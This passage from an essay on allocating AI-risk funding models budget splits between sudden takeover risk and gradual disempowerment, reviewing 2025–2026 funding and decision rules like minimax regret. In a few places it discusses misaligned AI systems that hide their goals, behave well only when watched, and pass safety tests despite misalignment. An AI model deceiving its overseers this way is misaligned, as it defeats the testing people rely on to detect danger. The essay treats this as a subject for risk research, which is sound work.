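as long as the result is between 0 and M. With 10 units, x reaches 10 when p ÷ (1 − p) = e², or about 7.4. Spending everything on the decisive side is therefore best only for someone whose credence in that model is above about 88%. With 3 units the threshold is about 65%, and with 20 it is about 98%.

The best split also depends on how likely catastrophe would be if each model were right. Someone might give the models equal credence but put the chance of catastrophe at 15% under the decisive model and 3% under the accumulative one. The decisive model then accounts for five times as much risk, and the best split is about 9 to 1 in its favor.

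Because both models can be true, the foundation could also base the split on the probability of each catastrophe, here 10% and 5%, rather than on its credence in each model. If the catastrophes are independent, the best split barely changes.

### Money that others have already spent

Few funders start with an untouched problem. Suppose that other people already spend 8 units on decisive measures and 1 on accumulative ones. The next unit would cut risk at these rates:

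decisive: 0.02 × e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.0040

accumulative: 0.01 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.0082

Spending on the decisive side yields about 0.40 percentage points per unit, compared with 0.82 on the accumulative side. The next unit should therefore go to the accumulative side, even though the funder thinks that model is only half as likely to be right as the decisive one.

The same holds for the next three and a half units. By then accumulative measures have about 4.5 units, the gap has shrunk to 3.47, and the funder should split any further money evenly. A funder with 10 new units would give about 6.8 to accumulative measures and 3.2 to decisive ones, roughly the reverse of the best split when nobody else was spending.

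Charitable funders call this consideration neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem receives from others. It matters only because returns diminish, so it isn't an additional reason to fund a problem. If the tenth unit of spending achieved as much as the first, existing spending would be irrelevant. A problem may also be neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing worth funding, in which case the low spending suggests that the problem is less tractable.

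Other funders may also react. If a foundation adds 1 unit to accumulative measures and a government responds by withdrawing 0.6, total spending on those measures rises by only 0.4. The foundation has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the 0.6 it withdrew.

### Lower tractability can reverse the answer

The example so far assumes that a unit of money works equally well against both dangers. Suppose instead that accumulative risk falls only as e^(−0.05y), so that each unit removes about 5% of what is left instead of 18%. With 8 units and 1 already spent, the accumulative rate becomes

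0.05 × 0.05 × e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.0024

which is below the decisive side's 0.0040. The next unit now belongs to the decisive side, although others already spend eight times as much there. The two sides break even when the accumulative coefficient is about 0.088, so accumulative measures would have to be a little less than half as effective to lose their advantage.

That is quite possible on present evidence. Bengio and colleagues found the resilience measures largely untested, and Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete and plausible plan against gradual disempowerment. But the decisive side has a similar problem, because researchers have no trusted way to detect hidden goals. Nobody has measured either coefficient. A funder could reasonably think that offline backups for hospitals work better than the average alignment project, and that a programme to "strengthen democracy" works worse. It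 therefore makes more sense to estimate tractability for each measure than for a whole model.

Lower tractability doesn't always justify spending less. With a budget of 10 and nothing yet spent, halving the accumulative coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the optimal spending on accumulative risk from 3.3 units to about 2. With a budget of 40, the same change raises it from about 18 units to 22. A large funder can reduce the more tractable risk so far that the less tractable one makes up most of what remains, and reducing that one requires heavy spending.

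### Measures that serve both models

A shared measure earns its value on both sides at once, so it can win without being the best on either. Imagine one that reduces each risk at a rate of 0.12, only 60% as well as a specialised measure. If D and A are the risks that remain, the next unit achieves

shared: 0.12 × (D + A)

specialised: 0.2 × D or 0.2 × A

At the best split in the worked budget, the remaining decisive risk (D) and accumulative risk (A) were both 2.6 points. At that split, shared measures remove risk at a rate of 0.12 × 5.2 ≈ 0.62 points per unit, compared with 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52 for specialised measures. When the two remaining risks are equal, a unit spent on a shared measure removes more risk if the measure is more than half as effective against each risk as a specialised measure is against one.

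If the foundation could buy as much of this measure as it liked, it would do best to spend 1.4 of its 10 units on specialised decisive measures, 8.6 on the shared one, and nothing on specialised accumulative measures. Total risk would be 4.5% instead of 5.2%. But good shared measures are limited. If only 2 units' worth existed, the foundation would buy those and spend 5.7 of the other 8 on specialised decisive measures and 2.3 on specialised accumulative ones. Total risk would then be about 5.0%.

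Side effects are subtracted from a measure's benefit. A decisive measure that reduces D at a rate of 0.2 but increases A at a rate of 0.05 is worth 0.2D − 0.05A. At the start, when D is 10 points and A is 5, that is 1.75 points per unit, compared with 2 without the side effect. As D falls, the side effect cancels a larger share of the benefit, so a licensing scheme that concentrates power might be worth its side effects at first but not worth expanding later.

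### What funders spent in 2025 and 2026

The largest figures for charitable funding come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The grantmaker expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

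Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. These figures are commitments, so a grant that lasts several years can make one year's total look larger than the work done that year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* states that over $200 million of what it directed that year, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer. Anyone adding up the field's funding has to avoid counting those donors' gifts twice.

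The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has only begun to give on this scale. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it equity in OpenAI or rights to more, and gave about $41 million that year, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That was about 0.02% of its assets. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

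Most of that $1 billion is not obviously for AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation had said it would invest at least that much over a year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the resilience programme alone. The foundation's longer-term pledge of $25 billion covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, but it hasn't published how the money will be split, so the pledge can't yet be counted towards either.

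Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), equivalent to $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Spread evenly over four years, the new money would raise the institute's yearly budget by half, to £90 million. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defence programmes, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

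### What companies spend on safety

Companies publish much less. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track how a developer divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20.

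Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Six per cent of $4.1 billion is about $250 million. This rough figure combines a share from one week of 2026 with a cost from 2025, and it leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the computing share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. The true amount in 2026 could be well above $250 million.

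People can also disagree about what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to count such work as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose rules for separating capabilities research from other research, along with audits of companies' computing records. They think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities research, but the error could be as large as the safety share itself if that share is about 6%.

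A company that wants more computing for safety has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits both lost services and delays. Taking the computing from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain once the developer finished its frontier research.

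In Gan's main case, safety work paid for by customers (and done mostly early) lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the danger is high, and from 25% to 14% if it is lower. These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, but the work cuts the accumulated hazard by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The accumulated hazard is −ln(1 − P), where P is the chance of catastrophe. As in the worked budget, the same work is worth more where there is more risk to remove. Gan chose the parameters, so these results illustrate how an allocation could work and don't measure what safety research achieves.

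### Which side does the money belong to?

Sorting this spending between the two risk models takes considerable judgement. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety, which Zaremba describes partly as keeping humanity in control of its models, is clearly a decisive measure, but the foundation has not published how it divides the $130 million among the four areas. The AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before release. This mainly addresses decisive risks, but the tests also cover misuse by ordinary criminals.

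Cyber defence is harder still, because it helps under both models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to help defenders of essential services through subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. Much of this is therefore in kind. If OpenAI values access at its normal price, that price is more than the access costs OpenAI, and perhaps more than it is worth to a water utility that has no staff to use it.

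The table sorts the 2026 figures in two ways and rounds the dollar amounts. The narrow count puts only the programme with "resilience" in its name on the accumulative side. The wide count adds biosecurity and cyber defence. The amounts cover different periods, so the totals are only a rough guide.

| Programme | Amount | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $1,000m | Decisive | Decisive |
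| UK AI Security Institute, one year plus the October increase | $240m | Decisive | Decisive |
| Anthropic's safety computing (rough conversion) | $250m | Decisive | Decisive |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $130m | Accumulative | Accumulative |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $150m | Left out | Accumulative |
| UK biosecurity | $220m | Left out | Accumulative |
| UK cyber defence | $175m | Left out | Accumulative |
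| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1,000m | Left out | Accumulative |
| **Decisive : accumulative** | | **$1,490m : $130m** | **$1,490m : $1,675m** |

On the narrow count, the decisive side gets more than 11 times as much as the accumulative side. On the wide count it gets slightly less, and most of the change comes from the Daybreak pledge. Without that pledge, the decisive side would get about 2.2 times as much on the wide count. Biosecurity also arguably belongs on the decisive side, because an engineered pandemic is an abrupt event. Moving it there, with Daybreak included, would give the decisive side about $1.9 billion and the accumulative side $1.3 billion. Anyone who calls one side neglected should therefore say which spending they counted.

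Almost none of this money goes to preventing gradual disempowerment, whichever count one uses. Biosecurity and cyber defence protect against shocks. The closest efforts are the British study of jobs, at £10 million a year, and a separate OpenAI Foundation programme on jobs and the economy. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. Local newspapers help people hold governments to account, but the grants are meant to let these nonprofits explore how AI could strengthen their own work, so counting the whole $50 million as protection for human influence would be generous.

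Even an agreed ratio would not settle where the next dollar should go, because the worked example measures spending in units and the table measures it in dollars. A unit is whatever sum removes about 18% of the remaining risk. With the example's credences and equal tractability, the accumulative side should get the next unit only if the decisive side is more than 3.47 units ahead. On the narrow count, the decisive side is $1,360 million ahead, which is more than 3.47 units if a unit costs less than about $390 million. If a unit costs $1 billion, both sides are still near the start of their curves, and the next dollar should go to the decisive side because that model is likelier. On the wide count, the decisive side isn't ahead, so it should get the next dollar whatever a unit costs.

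Nobody knows whether $390 million would remove 18% of either risk. A field can receive 11 times as much money as another and still have many good projects left to fund, so the funding ratios that neglectedness arguments usually rest on do not by themselves show where more money would help most.

### Should ordinary public spending count?

Governments spend far more on courts, schools, election offices and public health than anyone spends on AI safety, and all of these help a society withstand harm. If this spending counts towards reducing accumulative risk, the accumulative side looks very well funded. Weather forecasts also make a country more resilient to storms, but hardly anyone would call them protection against AI, and including even one weather service would distort the comparison. DSIT plans to give the Met Office, Britain's national forecaster, £1,467 million over four years, about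 six times the £240 million planned for the AI Security Institute before the October increase.

Counting ordinary public spending can change where the next unit should go. In the example with 8 units already on the decisive side, suppose that ordinary public spending protects against accumulating harm as well as 4 units of dedicated spending would. With the 1 unit already there, the accumulative side has the equivalent of 5 units. Its rate is then 0.01 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.0037, just below the decisive side's 0.0040, so the next unit should go to the decisive side instead.

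But that sum may count the same courts and schools twice. A person who estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe is presumably imagining a country with courts, schools and hospitals, so their protection has already lowered the estimate. Subtracting that protection again as "existing spending" would make accumulative risk look smaller than the person believes it is. To include general public spending consistently, one would have to start from the risk in a society without those institutions, which is very hard to imagine and even harder to estimate.

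It is better to count public money only where it pays for something the funder would otherwise have bought. If a health ministry already gives every hospital offline copies of its records, a foundation that planned to do so should fund something else. But the ministry's spending on nurses' wages doesn't reduce the useful work left for the foundation to fund. By this standard, Britain's £130 million for cyber defence should count and most of its courts budget should not, though a grant to help judges understand AI evidence should.

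A funder can also avoid much of the accounting by comparing the best unfunded proposals on each side. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and its refusals are better evidence of what the next dollar could achieve than its total spending is. It also says staff time is the main limit on its impact. When staff time is scarcer than money, the rule applies to hours instead of dollars. A grant that would cut risk by 0.02 points and take 50 hours to investigate is then a better choice than one that would cut it by 0.03 points and take 150 hours.

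This comparison favours fields that already have organisations able to write good proposals. Alignment research has many, but few groups have a costed plan for preserving people's influence over an automated economy. A funder that finds no such plan to support could pay several teams to develop one before concluding that the next dollar would achieve nothing there.

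## How should it be divided if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

The best split in the worked budget depended on a credence of two thirds in the decisive model, and critics doubt that anyone can justify such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, known as a reference class, or on a precise model of how the event comes about. Car insurers have records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to estimate how often a large one should strike. Neither method works for AI. No society has lost control of a superintelligence, and past animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution are almost no guide to whether one will.

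That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%.

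Track records don't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars.

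Estimates also depend on which possibilities are listed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the four ways that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think humanity might survive AI: a technical ceiling, a ban, alignment, and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Adding four ways to survive that nobody has thought of, with the same odds, would reduce it to 0.39%. Splitting oversight into kinds, some of which depend on alignment or a ban, instead raises it to 10.4%. Grossi concludes that no particular number or range is defensible. Cappelen and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that their list probably covers most of the plausible ways to survive. That is a fair reply to the 0.39% figure, but it still depends on a judgement about what the list leaves out.

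### Every split implies a weighting

A funder who refuses to state a probability still has to divide the money. We can work backwards from a given division to the credence it implies, using the formula for the best split. With 10 units, an even split matches a credence of 50% in the decisive model, and an 8 to 2 split matches 77%. The best split also depends on how dangerous and how tractable each risk is, so a division implies a combined judgement about credence, danger and tractability. Funders therefore can't avoid weighting the models, but their weights may still be inaccurate.

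Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also limited to public policy, though their title suggests a broader one. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. A rough credence of two thirds can therefore guide how a foundation spends its own money, but it is not enough to justify a regulator's ban on open-weight models.

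One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about probability. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a reasonable principle of liberal government, but the danger could be high even if nobody can meet the burden.

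### Minimax regret

One rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best available option would have done in the same circumstances. A decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could produce, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In the worked budget, the chance of catastrophe starts at 15% under whichever model is right. Spending all 10 units on the correct side would lower it to 15% × e^(−2), or about 2.0%. Regret is the remaining risk minus this minimum.

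| Decisive / accumulative units | Regret if the decisive model is right | Regret if the accumulative model is right | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 points | 13.0 points | 13.0 points |
| 6.7 / 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 / 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 / 10 | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |

The even split is best if the probabilities cannot be trusted. It protects against a mistaken credence, and for someone with a credence of two thirds, it raises expected risk by only 0.3 points compared with the 6.7 to 3.3 split.

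Climate researchers use the same rule when they cannot assign probabilities to competing models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares each candidate policy with the best policy for every modelled state of the world and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. Gan applies the rule to a developer that must commit a fixed share of its computing to safety before knowing how safety research works. In Gan's tests, committing early had little downside unless safety work also advanced capabilities.

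*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that minimax regret is easy to confuse with maximin. Maximin depends only on how bad the worst outcome is, not on how much of it was avoidable. Both rules recommend a 5 to 5 split when the two baseline risks are 15%. If the accumulative baseline is 3% instead, maximin gives about 9 units to the decisive side and minimax regret gives 7.4.

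That change also shows that minimax regret still depends on estimates. It requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe under each model, though not a credence in the models themselves, and nobody has a reference class for either estimate.

The answer also depends on the list of possibilities. Suppose the foundation lists gradual disempowerment separately, with its own 15% baseline and its own measures. Minimax regret then gives each danger a third of the budget. The decisive side's share drops from 5 units to 3.3, although nobody has learned anything new about takeovers.

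An option that the foundation rejects can still change the best split. For example, an all-or-nothing programme might cost all 10 units and remove decisive risk completely, but do nothing about accumulative risk. Its maximum regret would be 13.0 points, so the foundation would not choose it. But including it raises the best achievable result under the decisive model, which adds 2.0 points to every other option's regret under that model. The best split then moves from 5 units each to about 5.9 for decisive risk and 4.1 for accumulative risk. Gan's results have a similar limit, because Gan measures regret only against the best rule on a chosen grid of shares.

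*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) treats the list of possibilities as the problem. A decision-maker may discard a useful option if the list is too short, or keep options that a realistic list would have ruled out if it is too long. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which scales how much it counts. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. With full membership for the decisive model and half for the accumulative one, minimax regret would recommend about 6.1 units to 3.9. This method can reduce a possibility's influence without leaving it out altogether, but someone still has to choose the degree of membership, and Dominitz and Manski accept that this choice is subjective.

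### Robustness

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if their key assumptions are wrong. The no-regret measures meet this standard. It is less clear how the standard applies to a powerful measure that only one model supports.

Many such measures pass because they only have to be harmless. Research on detecting hidden goals would be largely wasted if no AI system ever had any, but apart from its cost it would do little damage. (If cost counted as harm, almost nothing would pass.) The rule excludes measures with harmful side effects, however large their benefits. Suppose a licensing law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 3 points if the decisive model is right and raise it by 0.1 points if the accumulative model is. Robustness rejects it. On expected risk,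 the law is worth passing for anyone whose credence in the decisive model exceeds

0.1 ÷ (3 + 0.1) ≈ 3.2%

A person would have to be very confident that the decisive model is wrong to refuse that trade. Excluding the model is therefore unfair in this case, but would be reasonable for a law whose possible harm is permanent or as large as its benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the standard unevenly. They reject nonproliferation partly because it would do damage if AI is normal technology, yet they recommend cautiously promoting open models, which by their own account could do damage if AI is not normal technology. The reader who objected to their earlier essay asked why they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible but don't also require policies to help if the risk is high. Leaving AI unregulated would fail the second requirement, because it is harmless only if the danger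 is small.

Robustness is more useful for redesigning a strong measure than for rejecting it. For example, legislators could make the licensing law expire after three years unless renewed, which would limit the damage if its assumptions are wrong.

### The scope problem for precaution

The precautionary principle is also meant to allow a decision without exact odds. Roughly, it forbids a policy that is sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. It needs a threshold because a rule against every catastrophic risk, however tiny, would forbid almost everything. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that defenders of the principle who accept trade-offs with ordinary benefits must either overlook small differences in catastrophic risk or ignore risks below some level.

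That concession creates a problem when risks add up. Vredenburgh takes it from the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, and applies it to AI. Suppose each new deployment adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and the threshold is 1%. Every deployment is far below the threshold. But 200 of them carry a combined risk of

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

which is well above it. Precaution permits each deployment taken singly and forbids the whole series. It may even require the single deployment, Vredenburgh argues, if the benefit is large, as with a medical tool. Nothing in the principle determines whether to judge one deployment or all 200. She adds that robustness cannot break the tie, because the two ways of framing the choice give opposite answers. In practice politics and habit will settle it, and the slow response to climate change makes her pessimistic about politicians taking the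 long view.

The problem is clearer in the accumulative model, but it also affects the decisive model. Each slightly more capable system adds a little to the chance of a takeover, and no single release looks like the one to stop.

Thoma thinks that precaution has to govern a series of choices over time, and that even then people will delay, partly because they disregard risks they have already run. Disregarding past risks is sensible for some dangers. If 100 deployments could each have started a takeover and none did, that danger has largely passed, provided the systems have since been withdrawn. Accumulated harm is different because the damage remains. A regulator who starts counting from zero after 100 deployments would ignore the lost skills and weakened institutions that make the next shock more dangerous.

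Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal use of the principle would require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes another year more likely and makes AI harder to remove, so a careful decision-maker would count those later risks when deciding whether to allow this year's development. A risk that keeps rising must also eventually cross whatever threshold the principle sets, even if nobody can tell when. They agree with Vredenburgh about the politics.

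Their reply establishes that there is a line, but a regulator needs to know where it is. One solution would be a risk allowance for the whole series of deployments. If the total for a decade were 1%, a regulator could approve about 100 deployments at 0.01% each and then stop. But this requires an estimate of the risk from each deployment, which is the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A limit on something countable, such as how many essential services may depend on one AI provider, would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

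### Worldview diversification

A large funder can also set separate budgets for different worldviews. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. These beliefs combine factual claims, moral values and views on how to reason under uncertainty.

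Karnofsky argues that even a funder who only wants to do the most good on average, and so should not mind the chance of achieving nothing, can do better by spreading its money across worldviews than by putting it all behind its best guess. His reason is that returns diminish steeply. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that, past a certain point, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $10 million does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending $100 million on the best alone yields 10 units, while spreading it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14.

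In a second argument, people with different values make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should support everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, while the others would gain a great deal. Working in several fields also keeps trained staff in place in case the funder changes its mind.

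Karnofsky says the argument about returns fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the rest, and he doesn't recommend diversifying even to someone who gives $100,000 a year. He also had no detailed method for setting the size of each share.

It also fits the two models of AI risk less well than it fits chickens and malaria. Both models concern the same outcome, existential catastrophe, so a funder can at least try to compare them in the same unit. Karnofsky treats the reduction of global catastrophic risk as one worldview. People may still disagree on one question of values, whether comfortable but permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Separate budgets could also help when people disagree about evidence. Someone who trusts theoretical arguments about superintelligence and someone who trusts only observed harms will produce very different estimates, and a protected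 budget keeps either set of estimates from determining the whole allocation.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows how fixed yearly budgets waste money. Suppose that this year the last $1 million in the decisive budget removes 0.01 points of risk, while an extra $1 million in the accumulative budget would remove 0.03, and that next year the figures are reversed. If the decisive side lends the accumulative side $1 million this year and gets it back next year, each side gives up 0.01 points of risk reduction and gains 0.03, with no change in total spending.

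Letting the budgets trade would fix this, but Sempere objects that the terms would depend on who bargained harder. He would prefer the funder to estimate the relative value of projects and apply the equal-marginal-value rule across causes and years. He admits such estimates are "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future, which is much of the reason for having separate budgets. For AI risk, loans between budgets look like a good compromise, because each side only has to compare its own projects from one year to the next.

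### What better evidence would be worth

A funder can pay to learn more about which model is right instead of choosing a rule for acting without knowing. In the worked example, the best split of 10 units leaves a 5.2% risk. A funder that knew for certain which model was right would spend everything on the interventions that model favors, and would reach the same risk with 5.3 units. It could therefore spend up to 4.7 of its 10 units on finding out for certain and be no worse off.

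That calculation uses the doubtful credence of two thirds, but the result doesn't depend much on it. The answer would be worth 5 units to someone at 50% and about 2.5 to someone at 90%. Real research is less conclusive. A study that identified the correct model four times out of five would be worth about 2.1 units at the original credence, or about a fifth of the budget.

Evidence shifts credence only if it is more likely under one model than the other. A finding four times as likely under the accumulative model as under the decisive one would change the odds from 2 to 1 in favor of the decisive model to 2 to 1 against it, and the best split would reverse from 6.7 and 3.3 to 3.3 and 6.7. A destructive AI-assisted cyberattack might not change the odds at all, because both models predict such attacks. More useful evidence for the decisive model would be systems that pursue the same hidden goal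 in many settings and behave well only when they think someone is watching. More useful evidence for the accumulative model would be hospitals and power companies coping for less time each year in repeated stress tests, or damage that keeps growing after governments try to repair it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They recommend funding research on how attackers actually use AI, and collaborations between researchers who disagree. They would also count the evidence a policy produces among its benefits. For example, an open model lets more people study its risks, while a closed one makes it easier to monitor how people use it. Making uncertainty reduction a goal is one of their best suggestions, since it doesn't require the two camps to agree on a probability first.

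A successful takeover would settle the argument too late for anyone to act on the answer. Reassuring evidence before then may be weak, because a misaligned system may be hiding its goals. Suppose such a system would pass a safety test 90% of the time and a well-aligned one 99%. A pass would lower the estimated probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 48%. Accumulating harm can also stay hidden, as the weakness of the banks did before the financial crisis.

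The most valuable studies therefore examine earlier steps in each chain. Researchers can train an AI model to have a hidden goal and see whether other researchers find it, and a government can rehearse the loss of a major AI provider. Speed matters as well as accuracy. If the foundation learns for certain which risk model is right after spending 5 of its 10 units, that knowledge is worth at most about 2.5 units, and it is worth nothing once the budget is gone.

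## Should the sudden danger be dealt with first?

A funder could spend nearly all its money on preventing an AI takeover now and turn to strengthening institutions once that danger has passed. Supporters of this plan argue that resilience is useless after extinction, that a takeover could come within years, and that AI systems that reliably served people could later help them repair their institutions.

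### One danger first, or one measure first?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, put an international ban ahead of all other resilience work. Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless people change course. He thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

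Krueger argues for putting a ban first, but he doesn't rank a takeover above gradual disempowerment. He lists both as routes to extinction, and a ban would obstruct both, because companies can't replace their staff with systems that nobody has built.

Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into stages more clearly in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to the same paper. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose everything. In Phase 2, they have to keep effective control of the future while AI outperforms them by a growing margin at nearly everything. Mowshowitz thinks people who get through Phase 1 will lose control in Phase 2 by default.

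He also thinks it is much harder to stop people using a powerful system than to stop companies developing it, since every firm and country that holds back falls behind those that don't. If so, gradual disempowerment may be easiest to prevent before the systems exist, which again favours Krueger's ban. But the phases describe the order in which people would face the two problems, and Mowshowitz wants work on the second to begin now.

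### How much does extinction discount later protection?

If the chance of a sudden catastrophe is h each year, the chance of getting through t years without one is

(1 − h)ᵗ

If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, the chance of reaching year ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Resilience is worthless after extinction, but that is a reason to discount by only about 18% the value of protection against a harm that would arrive in year ten.

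| Yearly chance of sudden catastrophe | Chance of reaching year ten | Discount on protection that pays off in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 20% | 11% | 89% |

A yearly risk of about 6.7% would halve the value of later protection. Someone as worried as Krueger might accept a figure that high, although his estimate covers both the decisive and accumulative routes and he doesn't divide it between them. Even then, an institutional programme would only have to be twice as effective as before to justify the same spending.

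The discount also applies in the other direction, because people who escape a takeover can still lose everything to accumulated harm. Let D be the chance of a sudden catastrophe and A the chance of a slow one if no sudden one comes first. The chance of escaping both is (1 − D)(1 − A). Eliminating the sudden danger raises that chance by D(1 − A), and eliminating the slow one raises it by A(1 − D). The first gain minus the second is D − A.

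If each danger has an 18% chance of occurring, removing either one raises the chance of avoiding both by about 14.8 percentage points, even if one would strike years before the other. Extinction would make later protection worthless, but that is not in itself a reason to prioritize the earlier danger. A funder needs another reason, such as evidence that the earlier danger is larger or cheaper to reduce.

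High estimates of sudden risk can weaken the case for some measures against it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to make reducing it look less valuable. Suppose a project lowers only this year's risk, by one percentage point. If the risk is 2% in each later year, the project raises the chance of surviving through year ten by 0.83 points. If it is 20%, the gain is only 0.13 points, because a catastrophe will probably happen in a later year anyway. A lasting ban avoids most of this problem because it lowers the risk every year.

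### Early dangers leave less time to work on them

There is a better argument for attending to early dangers, which is that only people alive and working now can do anything about them. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years out. His first model gives the value of a little extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, as

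(p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

where 1 stands for the early problem and 2 for the later one. Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work on it will prove, and r is all the work it will have received by the time people need a solution. Returns diminish, so a problem that will get ten times as much work in total gains a tenth as much from one more unit.

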